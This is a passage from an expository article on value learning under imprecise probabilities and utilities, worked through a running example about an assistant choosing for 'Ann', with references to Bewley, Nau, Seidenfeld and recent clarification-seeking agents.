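# Separating imprecise beliefs from imprecise utilities in value learning

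## Uncertain facts, uncertain values, and why a learner should tell them apart

Value learning is the task of inferring what people want from their behaviour, statements or feedback, so that a computer system can act on it. The system may be uncertain about facts, such as whether a flight has seats left, or about values, such as how much a traveller minds arriving late compared with paying a higher fare. Where the evidence doesn't support exact numbers, decision theory uses sets of probabilities for the facts and sets of utility functions for the values. A system acting on the traveller's behalf needs to distinguish the two because it can look up flights in a database but has to learn her preferences from what she says or does.

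### States, acts and missing rankings

In the standard description of a decision, a *state* is one way the unknown facts might turn out, a *consequence* is what the person ends up with, and an *act* is an option described by the consequence it yields in each state. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give the example of an employee handling a refund claim. The states differ in whether the product is faulty and whether the customer is telling the truth. The employee can refund at once, refuse, or have the product shipped back for inspection. Each consequence has two parts, a sum of money and whether the outcome fits the returns policy.

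Leonard Savage laid down axioms in the 1950s under which one probability distribution p and one utility function u reproduce a person's whole ranking of acts. She ranks each act f by its expected utility,

U(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. Her beliefs go into p and her tastes into u, and a consequence has the same utility in whichever state she receives it.

This result assumes completeness, which means that for any two acts, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. The theory's founders, von Neumann and Morgenstern, thought this "very dubious" as an idealisation, and Robert Aumann found it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (both quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau 2006) gives several reasons why completeness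 might fail. The person may have a limited ability to discriminate between options, several people may disagree, or there may be only partial information about her preferences. A value learner usually has only partial information, even when the person herself is not undecided.

Without completeness, the theory replaces single functions with sets of functions. A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that represents imprecise belief. It is usually closed and convex, meaning that it contains its limit points and every weighted average of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares it to a committee in which each member holds one definite opinion. Similarly, a set of utility functions represents imprecise tastes. Theorists commonly derive a ranking from a set by using the *unanimity rule*, under which one act ranks at least as high as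 another only if every member of the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. The economist Truman Bewley's model applies this rule to a credal set and a single utility function, while a *multi-utility representation* applies it to a set of utility functions.

Nau distinguishes three cases: only the probabilities are imprecise, only the utilities are, or both are. When both are imprecise, an analyst can list the probability distributions and utility functions separately and combine every distribution with every utility function, or keep a single list of *probability/utility pairs*, which may leave out some combinations.

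### Ann's options

Suppose an assistant has to choose for Ann, and there are two possible states. The worst consequence has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. The probability p of state 1 and the utility u(c) of a middling consequence c both lie in the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. Nothing links the two, so any p in the interval can be paired with any u(c) in it.

| Act | In state 1 | In state 2 | Expected utility |
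|---|---|---|---|
| X | c | c | u(c): from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Y | best | worst | p: from 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Even chance | coin toss between best and worst | the same coin toss | 0.5 |

Both intervals can come from the same kind of comparison. Under Nau's definitions, a person assigns c a utility of at least 0.3 if they like c at least as much as a lottery that gives the best consequence with probability 0.3 and the worst otherwise. They assign state 1 a probability of at least 0.3 if they like a bet on state 1 at least as much as that same lottery. Someone who asked Ann to compare X and then Y with such lotteries would record the same answers for both.

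The unanimity rule leaves X and the even chance unranked, because X does better if u(c) is 0.7 and worse if it is 0.3. The same goes for Y and the even chance. The rule also leaves X and Y unranked against each other, which is different from calling them equally good. If X and the even chance were equally good, improving the coin slightly, say to a 55% chance of the best consequence, would make it better than X. But X and the improved coin are still unranked, because 0.55 is also inside the interval.

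It also matters that p and u(c) vary independently. If p had equaled u(c) in every probability/utility pair on the list, X and Y would have had equal expected utility under every pair. They would then have been equally good under the rule, even though the intervals in the right-hand column would have been the same.

An assistant that has to act needs a rule more decisive than unanimity. Under *maximin*, it takes the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. Here that is the even chance, at 0.5, while X and Y tie at 0.3. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares maximin with several other rules, including maximax, which selects the option whose highest expected utility is greatest and would here favour X or Y, at 0.7. X and Y tie under both rules, although the uncertainty for one is whether Ann cares for c and for the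 other is whether state 2 obtains.

### Which information is worth getting

If the assistant observes the state before it chooses, Y becomes worth exactly 1 or exactly 0, and the value of X doesn't change. If it instead asks Ann about c and she gives a definite answer, X gets an exact value, but the value of Y stays unresolved.

Suppose the assistant can choose only between Y and the even chance. If it checks the state first, it can take Y in state 1 and the even chance in state 2. This plan has expected utility p + 0.5(1 − p), which lies between 0.65 and 0.85, compared with 0.5 for always taking the even chance. Asking Ann about c would not help, because c is not available. If the choice is instead between X and the even chance, checking the state does not help, but asking Ann gives the assistant the better of u(c) and 0.5, a gain of up to 0.2 over the even chance. An assistant that has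 stored only "somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7" for each option cannot tell which of these situations it is in.

Under maximin, looking at the state raises the guaranteed value from 0.5 to 0.65. Asking Ann doesn't raise it at all, because she may answer that c is worth 0.3, so a strict maximin assistant would give up nothing to get her answer. The guarantee rises when the assistant sees how the chance event came out, but not when it only learns which member of the set is correct. A report of the exact probability of state 1 would also leave the guarantee at 0.5, so the difference isn't a bias towards facts over values.

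The general principle that information is worth what it adds to the quality of the later choice is old. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) build an assistant around it in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answer to a possible question under each guess, and asks only if acting on the answer, minus a penalty for asking, beats acting now. They contrast this with picking the questions that reduce uncertainty the most, which can favour questions with no bearing on the task. A question about c when c is not on offer is one example. On a benchmark of household tasks with simulated users, their assistant met 56 to 59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a rival trained specifically in when to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. However, the hidden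 quantity in their model is the user's intent, so the assistant never has to choose between asking her and checking facts about the world.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study that decision in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, using customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer and the agent can query a database. In one case, a customer wants a "later" flight. An agent that only asks questions learns the preference but also asks the customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. An agent that only checks the database finds the reservation and the available flights, but books the wrong one because it never learns what "later" means.

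Their method has the agent sample several guesses at the customer's goal and, under each guess, assign probabilities to its own next action. Entropy measures how spread out such probabilities are, and the total splits exactly into two parts:

H(action) = I(action; goal) + H(action | goal).

The term I(action; goal) measures how much the guesses disagree about what to do, and when it is high, the agent goes to the customer. The term H(action | goal) measures the average uncertainty about the action that remains once the goal is fixed, and when it is high, the agent goes to the database. Suppose there are two equally likely goals and two possible actions. If each goal makes a different action certain, the total entropy is one bit, all of it from disagreement. If the two actions are equally likely under either goal, the total is still one bit, but none of it comes from disagreement. Like Ann's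 interval, the total entropy is the same in both cases, so the agent can't use it to decide where to look.

Of 19,022 events that Li and colleagues classified, 89.1% concerned information on the world's side and 10.9% information on the user's side. Customer service probably exaggerates the imbalance, since the database holds most of what matters and customers want fairly simple things. An agent that chose between asking and checking completed 28.2% of tasks, compared with 25.2% for one that could only ask, 22.9% for one that could only check and 17.4% for one that did neither. But on the 50 airline tasks, the check-only agent did about as well as the full method (30.0% against 29.3%), and on the 115 retail tasks it did slightly worse than the agent that did neither. These figures come from a small model. With a stronger model as the agent, success rose from 37.1% to 48.2%, which is better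 evidence that the gain isn't limited to weak agents.

Li and colleagues have the agent ask the user first, because which facts are relevant may depend on the goal. Ann's case shows that this order isn't always right. When X, Y and the even chance are all available, the assistant should check the state first, because in state 1 it will take Y whatever Ann thinks of c. It needs her opinion only in state 2. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) takes a cruder approach. Its prompt requires the agent to score how underspecified the request is, separately from its confidence in its action, and to ask for clarification once that score reaches a threshold.

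### When the person does not know either

All of this assumes that Ann has an answer to give. In *Rational Choice Using Imprecise Probabilities and Utilities*, Weirich describes a person who assigns a precise utility to a thousand dollars but not to a lottery ticket that might win it, because she doesn't know how many tickets are in the draw. Her problem is with Y. He also describes a person who has a problem with X: she has never eaten passion fruit, so she can't say precisely how much she would like to eat it. More information would help the first person, but the second needs experience, and Weirich holds that no amount of reflection can replace it.

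The interval for u(c) can mean that Ann has a settled taste unknown to the assistant, or that she has no settled taste yet. If she has none, she will either have no answer to a question about c or make one up on the spot, so letting her try a little of c would help more than asking. Common training methods for language models hide this difference because people comparing two answers have to pick one, even when they cannot rank them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who has to choose between options she cannot compare will look less than fully rational to the learner, since she may choose one way today and the other way tomorrow. The learner then attributes her inconsistency to error instead of a gap in her preferences.

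A learner should also separate beliefs from tastes because the assistant may know more than the person it learns from. The probabilities behind Ann's choices are hers. If the assistant has seen that state 2 obtains, it should drop her opinion about the state and keep her tastes when it acts for her. It can't do this with only an estimate that "Ann values Y at about 0.5". Benavoli and colleagues have their learner estimate the value of acts directly, without splitting it into p and u. They point out that the split is still available if the person's choices happen to treat consequences alike in every state. To make the split, the learner needs values across a rich range of acts, and a single value for each option currently available is not enough.

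### A theory of learning with imprecise beliefs

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. It replaces the single probability distribution of Bayesian learning with a credal set, or something more general, and the agent chooses by maximin. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, but they now recommend that newcomers read Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead.

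Kosoy illustrated the idea on the podcast AXRP with an infinite string of bits. A hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is zero. The matching credal set contains every distribution on which that holds, whatever it implies about the odd-numbered bits, so the agent can use the pattern without a model of the other bits. The imprecision here is only about facts. However, to keep an agent's plans consistent as observations arrive, Kosoy and Appel had to attach to the probabilities a record of the utility expected in the branches that did not occur. An object meant to represent belief therefore also contains information about utility.

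Whether the two kinds of imprecision can be separated depends partly on theory and partly on data. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) distinguishes "indecisiveness in beliefs" from "indecisiveness in tastes" and looks for axioms that characterise each. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) proposes separate measures of the incompleteness in a person's beliefs and in her tastes, with ways to elicit them. An infra-Bayesian agent that has to learn what Ann wants needs to ask her about X and check the world about Y. If it has scored both at 0.3, the question is whether it still has any information from which to work this out.

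## Theorems that place the imprecision in beliefs alone or in utilities alone

An assistant that watches Ann can learn whether her probabilities or her utilities are imprecise only if the two kinds of imprecision leave different gaps in her rankings. Theorists have worked out which gaps appear when only her probabilities are imprecise and when only her utilities are. Most of this work uses a framework that Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963.

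### The Anscombe–Aumann framework

Savage's acts yield a definite consequence in each state, whereas an Anscombe–Aumann act yields a lottery over prizes with known probabilities, as with a fair coin. The states come without probabilities. A person can mix any two acts f and h into the act αf + (1 − α)h, which in each state gives f's lottery with probability α and h's with probability 1 − α. A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state. Ann's X is constant because she gets c whatever happens, and the even chance is also constant, but Y is not.

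Write f ≽ g when Ann ranks f at least as high as g. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, set out the standard axioms. Besides completeness, they include transitivity, under which f ≽ g and g ≽ h imply f ≽ h. Monotonicity requires f ≽ g whenever f's lottery is at least as good as g's in every state, and continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking as the mixing weights change. Independence requires that

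f ≽ g if and only if αf + (1 − α)h ≽ αg + (1 − α)h

for any third act h and any α strictly between 0 and 1, so adding the same chance of h to both sides doesn't alter the comparison. As in Savage's theorem, anyone who satisfies all of these, and isn't indifferent between everything, ranks each act f by its expected utility E_p[u(f)], for a single p and a single u. The utility of a lottery is the average utility of its prizes.

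Dropping completeness entirely allows imprecision in either beliefs or utilities. A theorem that confines the imprecision to one of them has to assume completeness for some acts but not for others.

### Several probabilities and one utility

Bewley's model keeps completeness for constant acts. Ann may be unable to rank some acts, but she can rank any two lotteries whose probabilities she knows. Faro (2014), in *Variational Bewley Preferences*, reads this condition as meaning that any incompleteness comes entirely from uncertainty about the states. With the other axioms in place, there is one utility function u and a credal set P such that

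f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P.

A short geometric argument gives the set P. Ann's ranking of constant acts fixes u, which turns each act into a list of utilities, one per state. Independence implies that only the difference between two lists matters, so her ranking can be described by the set C of favourable differences. Any positive multiple of a favourable difference is also favourable, and by transitivity so is the sum of two of them, so C is a convex cone. If her ranking is complete, C contains either d or −d for every difference d and fills half the space. By monotonicity, the direction perpendicular to its boundary has no negative entries, and scaling those entries to add up to 1 gives the distribution p. Without completeness, C is narrower. It is the intersection of several half-spaces, each of which gives its own p, and these distributions make up P.

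In Ann's case, the difference between Y and the even chance is (1 − 0.5, 0 − 0.5), or (0.5, −0.5). Its expected value is p − 0.5, which is positive when p is 0.7 and negative when p is 0.3. C contains neither this difference nor its negative, so she cannot rank Y against the even chance.

### One probability and several utilities

Work on imprecise tastes began with lotteries, without states or beliefs. As Evren (2012) explains in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, in 1962 Aumann looked for a single utility function that agrees with all of a person's strict preferences and indifferences. Maximising that function never selects an option she considers worse than another available one. But the function also ranks the pairs she left unranked, so nobody can tell from it which pairs those were.

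In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok replaced the single function with a set. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, gives a version for finitely or countably many prizes. A ranking of lotteries is reflexive (each lottery ranks at least as high as itself), transitive and continuous, and satisfies independence, if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

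q ≽ r if and only if E_q[u] ≥ E_r[u] for every u in U.

The geometry is the same as for Bewley's model, except that the cone consists of differences between lotteries and the directions that bound it are utility functions. Leonetti shows that when there are uncountably many prizes, these axioms do not guarantee such a set of utility functions for lotteries with finitely many prizes each. The original theorem does cover some uncountable sets of prizes, such as all sums of money up to a limit, but it requires a stronger form of continuity.

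Evren also points out that a single member of U may give equal values to two lotteries when the person strictly prefers one. For example, Ann strictly prefers c to a lottery that gives her the best consequence with probability 0.3 and the worst otherwise, because every utility function in her range ranks c at least as high and all but one rank it higher. The exception is the function with u(c) = 0.3, which ranks them equally. An assistant that maximised only this function might give her the lottery when she could have had c.

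To bring the states back in, the *single-prior multi-utility model* adds one probability distribution p (a "prior" in the economists' vocabulary):

f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every u in U.

### The constant-act test and the bet test

Under Bewley's model, Ann can rank any two constant acts, because each has an exact utility and the probabilities of the states make no difference. Under the single-prior multi-utility model, she can rank any two *bets*, which are acts that pay the best consequence in some states and the worst in the rest. If every u in U assigns 1 to the best consequence and 0 to the worst, then a bet's expected utility under every u is the probability of winning it. The same is true of a coin toss between the best and worst consequences, so she can also compare bets with coin tosses.

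| Comparison | Several probabilities, one utility | One probability, several utilities | Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and the even chance | always ranked | may be unranked | unranked |
| Y and the even chance | may be unranked | always ranked | unranked |
| X and Y | may be unranked | may be unranked | unranked |

Neither model fits Ann, since she can rank neither X nor Y against the even chance. Her failure to rank X against Y does not help identify the source of her uncertainty, because someone who valued c at exactly 0.5 but had p anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 would also leave X and Y unranked. So would someone who was sure that p was 0.5 but had u(c) anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

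The tests are better at ruling models out than at confirming them. One unranked pair of constant acts is enough to reject Bewley's model, but a hundred ranked pairs don't show that Ann can rank the next one. The bet test also requires that every utility function in the set have the same best and worst consequences, and that the values of those two consequences not vary with the state. If winning might be worth more to Ann in state 1 than in state 2, a gap between two bets could come from her tastes rather than her beliefs.

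### A property shared by the two models

Ok and colleagues studied the two models together in the Anscombe–Aumann framework without the completeness axiom. They first characterised the single-prior model axiomatically.

If Ann has a single p, each act f is exactly as good to her as a constant act, the lottery she gets by averaging f's lotteries with the weights p(s). This is because every u in the set gives the average of several lotteries the average of their utilities. With p = 0.5, for example, Y would be exactly as good as the even chance. Conversely, suppose there is one p such that Ann is indifferent between every act and its average. She can then compare f and g by comparing their averages, which are plain lotteries, and the theorem of Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok supplies the set of utilities. Axioms for one probability and several utilities must therefore imply that a person treats every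 uncertain act as a lottery with known odds. In Bewley's model with p from 0.3 to 0.7, by contrast, no lottery is exactly as good as Y.

Ok and colleagues also show that, under independence and continuity, "a partial completeness property" characterises the two models jointly. A preference with this property fits either Bewley's model or the single-prior model, so any imprecision is in beliefs alone or in utilities alone.

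A learner that knew Ann's preferences had this property could infer a lot from one observation. If it saw that she couldn't rank X against the even chance, it could rule out Bewley's model and conclude that her probabilities are exact, so she must be able to rank Y against any coin. The inference fails if the learner merely assumes the property. The real Ann satisfies transitivity, monotonicity, independence and continuity, but fits neither model. The learner would treat her hesitation over Y as noise and try to estimate an exact probability that she doesn't have. It's also hard to see why someone with unsettled tastes should have settled beliefs, as the property requires.

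In *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences*, Galaabaatar and Karni (2013) give new axioms for Bewley's model and for the multi-utility model. In a working paper, *Objective and Subjective Expected Utility with Incomplete Preferences*, they derive Bewley's model and the multi-utility model with complete beliefs as special cases of a model that allows imprecision in both beliefs and utilities.

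Zaffalon and Miranda (2017), in *Axiomatising Incomplete Preferences through Sets of Desirable Gambles*, note that the literature uses different axioms for the two one-sided cases and show that a single simple formulation covers both. They describe acts as gambles whose payoffs depend on both the prize and the state. Utilities are then mathematically probabilities too, and "it is only the interpretation that differs". This is why the tests above depend on knowing which acts are constant and which consequences are best and worst.

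### From unanimity to a choice

Ann still has to do something when she can't rank two options. In Bewley's theory, as Faro describes it, she keeps whatever she already has. Her choice between Y and the even chance therefore depends on which one she starts with, even though her beliefs and tastes are the same in both cases. An assistant that chooses from a new set of options may have no such default.

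*Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) gives each person two rankings. She ranks f over g "objectively" if she can convince others that she is right to, and "subjectively" if others can't convince her that she is wrong. Under the paper's axioms, one set of probability distributions and one utility function represent both rankings. The objective ranking follows Bewley's unanimity rule, and the subjective ranking is maximin over the same set.

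If the subjective ranking is complete and continuous, two conditions linking it to the objective ranking are enough to derive maximin from unanimity. First, whatever Ann ranks objectively, she ranks the same way subjectively. Second, if she does not objectively rank an act at least as high as a given constant act, she subjectively prefers the constant act. Faro uses a condition like the second, called "default to certainty", in a related theorem.

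The links determine how Ann compares Y with a lottery that gives the best consequence with probability k and the worst otherwise. Y is objectively at least as good as the lottery exactly when k is 0.3 or less, because 0.3 is the lowest probability that any distribution in the set gives state 1. For those values of k, Ann also ranks Y at least as high subjectively, by the first link. For any larger k, she prefers the lottery, by the second link. She therefore values Y at 0.3, its lowest expected utility. The pessimism comes from the second link, which has her take the lottery, whose probabilities are known, whenever the distributions don't all rank Y at least as high.

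This argument measures other acts against constant acts, so Ann must be able to rank the constant acts. She can't if her tastes are imprecise, because c is itself a constant act and has no exact utility. If we instead measure acts only against coin tosses between the best and worst consequences, the same reasoning gives X a value of 0.3. But unlike a unanimity ranking, a maximin ranking over several utility functions can change when one of them is rescaled.

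### What maximin hides

Suppose two evaluators score two options. Option F gets (1, 3), meaning 1 from the first evaluator and 3 from the second, and option G gets (3, 2). Maximin picks G, because its lowest score is 2 and F's is 1. The second evaluator prefers F, so the unanimity rule leaves the pair unranked. Someone who sees only maximin's ranking can't tell whether either evaluator preferred F, because maximin would also rank G above F if F had scored (1, 1).

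Further choices can reveal the objection. Suppose a third option, H, scores (4, 0). A 50–50 mixture of F and H scores (2.5, 1.5), and a 50–50 mixture of G and H scores (3.5, 1). The second evaluator's score is now the lower one for both mixtures, so maximin favours the mixture with F, 1.5 to 1. This reversal violates independence, and it couldn't have happened if both evaluators had preferred G to F.

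These numbers would be the same whether the evaluators were two probability distributions or two utility functions. In Ann's case, though, only her imprecise beliefs produce reversals. Let Y′ be the opposite of Y, with the best consequence in state 2 and the worst in state 1. Under maximin, Y and Y′ are worth 0.3 each. A single probability couldn't make both worth 0.3, because the two bets' values would then add up to 1. Ann prefers a 40% chance of the best consequence, worth 0.4, to Y, but her preference reverses when she mixes each equally with Y′. The mixture of Y and Y′ is worth 0.5 whatever p is, while the mixture of the 40% chance and Y′ is worth 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35.

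Ann's imprecise taste for c produces no reversals. An act can only give her c with some probability, possibly zero, so its expected utility never falls as u(c) rises and always reaches its minimum at u(c) = 0.3. Maximin therefore ranks every act as it would if Ann definitely valued c at 0.3. An assistant that had kept her complete maximin ranking of all possible acts could recover the interval for p but not the interval for u(c), because someone with the same imprecise beliefs who definitely valued c at 0.3 would have the same ranking.

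The difference arises because a bet on state 2 hedges a bet on state 1, but nothing available to Ann gains value when c loses it. If another consequence d were worth more to her exactly when c was worth less, a mixture of c and d would be a hedge, and reversals could appear for tastes too. So when a system reduces imprecise values to a maximin ranking, how much information it loses about them depends on how the possible utilities of different consequences are linked.

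### Variants that change the bet test

Some theorists have relaxed Bewley's model while keeping a single utility function. In these variants, the constant-act test works as before, but the bet test is harder to interpret.

Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, argues that whether a person can rank two acts depends on what is at stake. In his example, someone has seen fifteen draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls, and nine were black. She might well accept a small bet on black but have no settled preference about a bet 100,000 times as large. Hill notes that the small bet is worth taking if more than 40% of the balls are black, and that a statistical test at the 10% level rejects the hypothesis that only 40% are. Stricter tests, which seem appropriate when more money is involved, do not reject it.

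Independence would require Ann to treat the two bets alike, so Hill applies it only where she has a definite preference. He weakens transitivity in the same way, because full transitivity would require anyone willing to raise the stakes by a small step at each of 100,000 stages to accept the large bet. Small bets can therefore mislead a learner. Ann may rank every small bet it offers her, which would suggest an exact probability, and then be unable to rank a large one.

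Forced choices are no easier to interpret, because a person can make them in two ways, which Hill distinguishes. She might use only the beliefs in which she has enough confidence for the stakes, like a government that bases climate policy only on scientific certainties. Or she might use all her beliefs, including hunches, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling.

Faro's own model gives some probability distributions more weight than others. He describes the head of a central bank who consults economists and doesn't want a minor adviser's slight objection to block a large gain. Each distribution p gets a tolerance η(p), which is zero for at least one of them, and

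f ≽ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] + η(p) ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p.

The two evaluators in the example can be treated as distributions, the first with a tolerance of 0 and the second with a tolerance of 1. Moving from F to G is a loss of exactly 1 under the second distribution, which its tolerance allows, so G now ranks above F and the gap disappears. When there is no gap, then, the distributions may still disagree, but by no more than the tolerances. However, tolerances mean that transitivity can fail, and Faro shows that a person may even prefer f to g, g to h and h to f. Requiring transitivity makes every tolerance either zero or infinite, which gives Bewley's model again.

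Nakamura and Yanagita discuss a harder case for the bet test, the *justifiable preferences* that Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper introduced in 2011. Under these preferences, f ranks at least as high as g if at least one distribution in the set supports that ranking. The preferences are complete however many distributions the set contains. If Ann followed this rule with p from 0.3 to 0.7, she would rank Y and the even chance each at least as high as the other. This looks like a tie, so she would pass the bet test even though she has no single value for p.

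Her preferences would not be transitive. She would also be indifferent between Y and a 55% chance of the best consequence, although she strictly prefers a 55% chance to a 50% one. Nakamura and Yanagita consider a weak form of transitivity that excludes this pattern. If a constant act x ranks at least as high as an act f, and f ranks at least as high as a constant act y, then x must rank at least as high as y. A learner that finds no gaps in Ann's preferences among bets therefore needs to improve one side of an apparent tie slightly and ask again. If she still reports a tie, she has more than one probability in mind.

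## Theorems that allow both beliefs and utilities to be imprecise

Ann cannot rank X or Y against the even chance, so a model of her needs several probabilities and several utility functions. The model must also specify which probabilities go with which utility functions. The pairing doesn't affect the range of values for X or for Y, but it matters for any act whose value depends on both.

### Free and linked pairing

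An act Z that yields c in state 1 and the worst consequence in state 2 has expected utility p · u(c). In Ann's case, p and u(c) can vary independently, so the expected utility of Z ranges from 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The opposite act Z′, which yields c in state 2 and the worst consequence in state 1, has the same range.

Now suppose the assistant also works for a couple, Ben and Cara, who both have exact beliefs and utilities. Ben gives state 1 a probability of 0.3 and c a utility of 0.7, while Cara gives state 1 a probability of 0.7 and c a utility of 0.3. The assistant ranks one act at least as high as another on the couple's behalf only if both of them do.

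| Act | In state 1 | In state 2 | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | c | c | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Y | best | worst | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Z | c | worst | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Z′ | worst | c | 0.09 to 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.09 |

If the assistant compared X and Y with lotteries between the best and worst consequences, it would record the range 0.3 to 0.7 for each bet, both for Ann and for the couple. But Ben and Cara each value Z at 0.21, so they both prefer a 30% chance of the best consequence to Z, while Ann can't rank the two. The separate ranges for p and u(c) omit this shared preference.

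Ann's case involves *free pairing*, in which every probability on one list can go with every utility function on another. The couple's case involves *linked pairing*, in which a single list contains probability/utility pairs. If the assistant stored only the couple's two ranges and combined them freely, it would in effect add two imaginary people to the household. One of them would use 0.7 for both numbers, value Z at 0.49 and block the 30% chance, which Ben and Cara both prefer to Z.

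Links also affect what the assistant can learn from a question. Suppose the assistant gets a message from the couple's shared account and doesn't know which of them wrote it. If it asks how much the writer values c and the answer is 0.7, it can tell that the writer is Ben, who gives state 1 a probability of 0.3. It learns nothing about Ann's p from that answer.

Nau observes that free pairing arises naturally when an analyst assesses beliefs and tastes independently, as analysts often do, but he finds no compelling axioms for it. For an act f and a probability distribution p, let f_p be the lottery obtained by averaging f's lotteries with the weights p(s). Free pairing does, however, imply that Ann ranks f at least as high as g exactly when she ranks f_p at least as high as g_p for every p in her credal set.

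The couple's joint ranking violates this condition. Both prefer the 30% chance to Z, but with p = 0.7, Z averages to a 70% chance of c, which Ben values at 0.49. A learner that has found the range of p from bets can therefore look for links by asking about lotteries. The condition is plausible for someone whose beliefs and tastes have separate origins. But rationality doesn't require it, since neither Ben nor Cara is irrational and the assistant is only respecting what they agree on.

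### Why an average of two pairs is usually not a pair

For any probability/utility pair, write

v(s, c) = p(s) · u(c).

This is the expected utility of an act that yields c in state s and the worst consequence otherwise, so v(1, c) is the value of Z and v(2, c) is the value of Z′. The value of any other act is a sum of such terms, weighted by the chances the act gives to each consequence in each state.

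Suppose the assistant compromises by averaging Ben's v and Cara's v. The average gives each state a probability of 0.5. It values Z at 0.21 and Z′ at (0.49 + 0.09)/2 = 0.29. Dividing these values by the probabilities of the states gives c a utility of 0.42 in state 1 and 0.58 in state 2. Decision theorists call this a *state-dependent utility*, because the value of c varies with the state. The average is therefore not a probability/utility pair. An assistant that maximised it would act as if c were better in state 2, although neither Ben nor Cara thinks so.

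Unequal weights don't help, because a weighted average of two probability/utility pairs is itself such a pair only if the two have the same probabilities or the same utilities, or if one of them gets all the weight. *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 1995) reports a stronger result. If two people have different beliefs and different utilities but agree on the order of at least two prizes, then the only probability/utility pairs that respect all their shared strict preferences are their own two. So no compromise between Ben and Cara, with a single belief and a single stable taste, will always agree with them when they agree with each other.

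This makes the set of pairs awkward to work with. The geometric argument for the one-source models derives probabilities or utilities from the half-spaces that bound the cone of favourable differences. When both beliefs and utilities are imprecise, each half-space gives a function v, but v need not equal p times u. The functions v that agree with a ranking form a convex set, but those that split into p times u may be isolated points in it, as they are for the couple.

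The joint ranking under the unanimity rule also doesn't show which averages are on the list. If Ben and Cara both rank f at least as high as g, so does every average of the two, so adding averages doesn't change the ranking. Similarly, Ann's entire ranking can be produced from the four pairs that combine a p of 0.3 or 0.7 with a u(c) of 0.3 or 0.7. Since v is linear in p for a fixed utility and linear in u(c) for a fixed probability, the v of every other pair is an average of the v's of those four. Ben and Cara are two of the four, so the couple can rank everything that Ann can and more.

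Choices from larger menus can reveal more than pairwise rankings. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, study a rule that accepts an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair in the set. Suppose the menu consists of Y, the opposite bet Y′ and a 55% chance of the best consequence. Ben would take Y′ and Cara would take Y, each with an expected utility of 0.7, so the rule doesn't accept the 55% chance for the couple. The rule does accept it for Ann, because her set includes p = 0.5, which makes both bets worth only 0.5. If her set contained only its four extreme pairs, the 55% chance would no longer be acceptable, even though no pairwise ranking would change. Seidenfeld and colleagues find that, for imprecise probabilities, choices of this kind distinguish any two different sets. A learner that only asks for comparisons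 between two options misses this information.

### How much ordinary state-independence guarantees

Nau's paper works out which axioms lead to which kind of set when there are finitely many states and consequences. He starts with five axioms, of which A1 to A3 are transitivity (with reflexivity), independence and continuity. A4 ranks every consequence, as a constant act, between the best and the worst, and A5 makes the best strictly better than the worst. A ranking satisfies all five if and only if there is a closed, convex, non-empty set of functions v such that f ranks at least as high as g exactly when every v in the set gives f at least as high a value as g.

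There are no probabilities yet. The axioms even allow Ann to prefer the worst consequence to the best one in state 2, as long as she prefers the best one overall. Then v(2, best) would be negative, so it couldn't be the probability of state 2.

Anscombe and Aumann's remaining axiom, which Nau calls A6 or *state-independence*, rules this out. Ann compares two lotteries "conditional on E" by comparing acts that differ only within the event E. If she ranks one constant lottery at least as high as another conditional on E, and she gives E some minimum probability above zero, A6 requires her to rank the two lotteries the same way conditional on every other event. The best and worst consequences are then best and worst in every state. If their utilities are scaled to 1 and 0 in each state, v(s, best) becomes a probability for state s, and v(s, c) divided by v(s, best) is the utility of c in that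 state.

With complete preferences, only one v remains, and A6 forces it to be a probability/utility pair, which is Anscombe and Aumann's theorem. Without completeness, Nau shows that A6 guarantees only that the set contains at least one pair, and that pairs attain the highest and lowest values of every constant act. The range for a constant act like X is therefore sound, but the range for an act that varies with the state may depend on functions v that no pair matches. A6 has less effect without completeness because it can only transfer conditional preferences that Ann has. If she can't rank two lotteries conditional on state 1, A6 has no preference between them to transfer to state 2.

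An example of Nau's with three states shows how large the difference can be. An act W yields the worst consequence in state 1, c in state 2 and the best in state 3. The person makes four judgements:

- Each state has a probability of at least 0.1.
- W is at least as good as an even chance of the best consequence.
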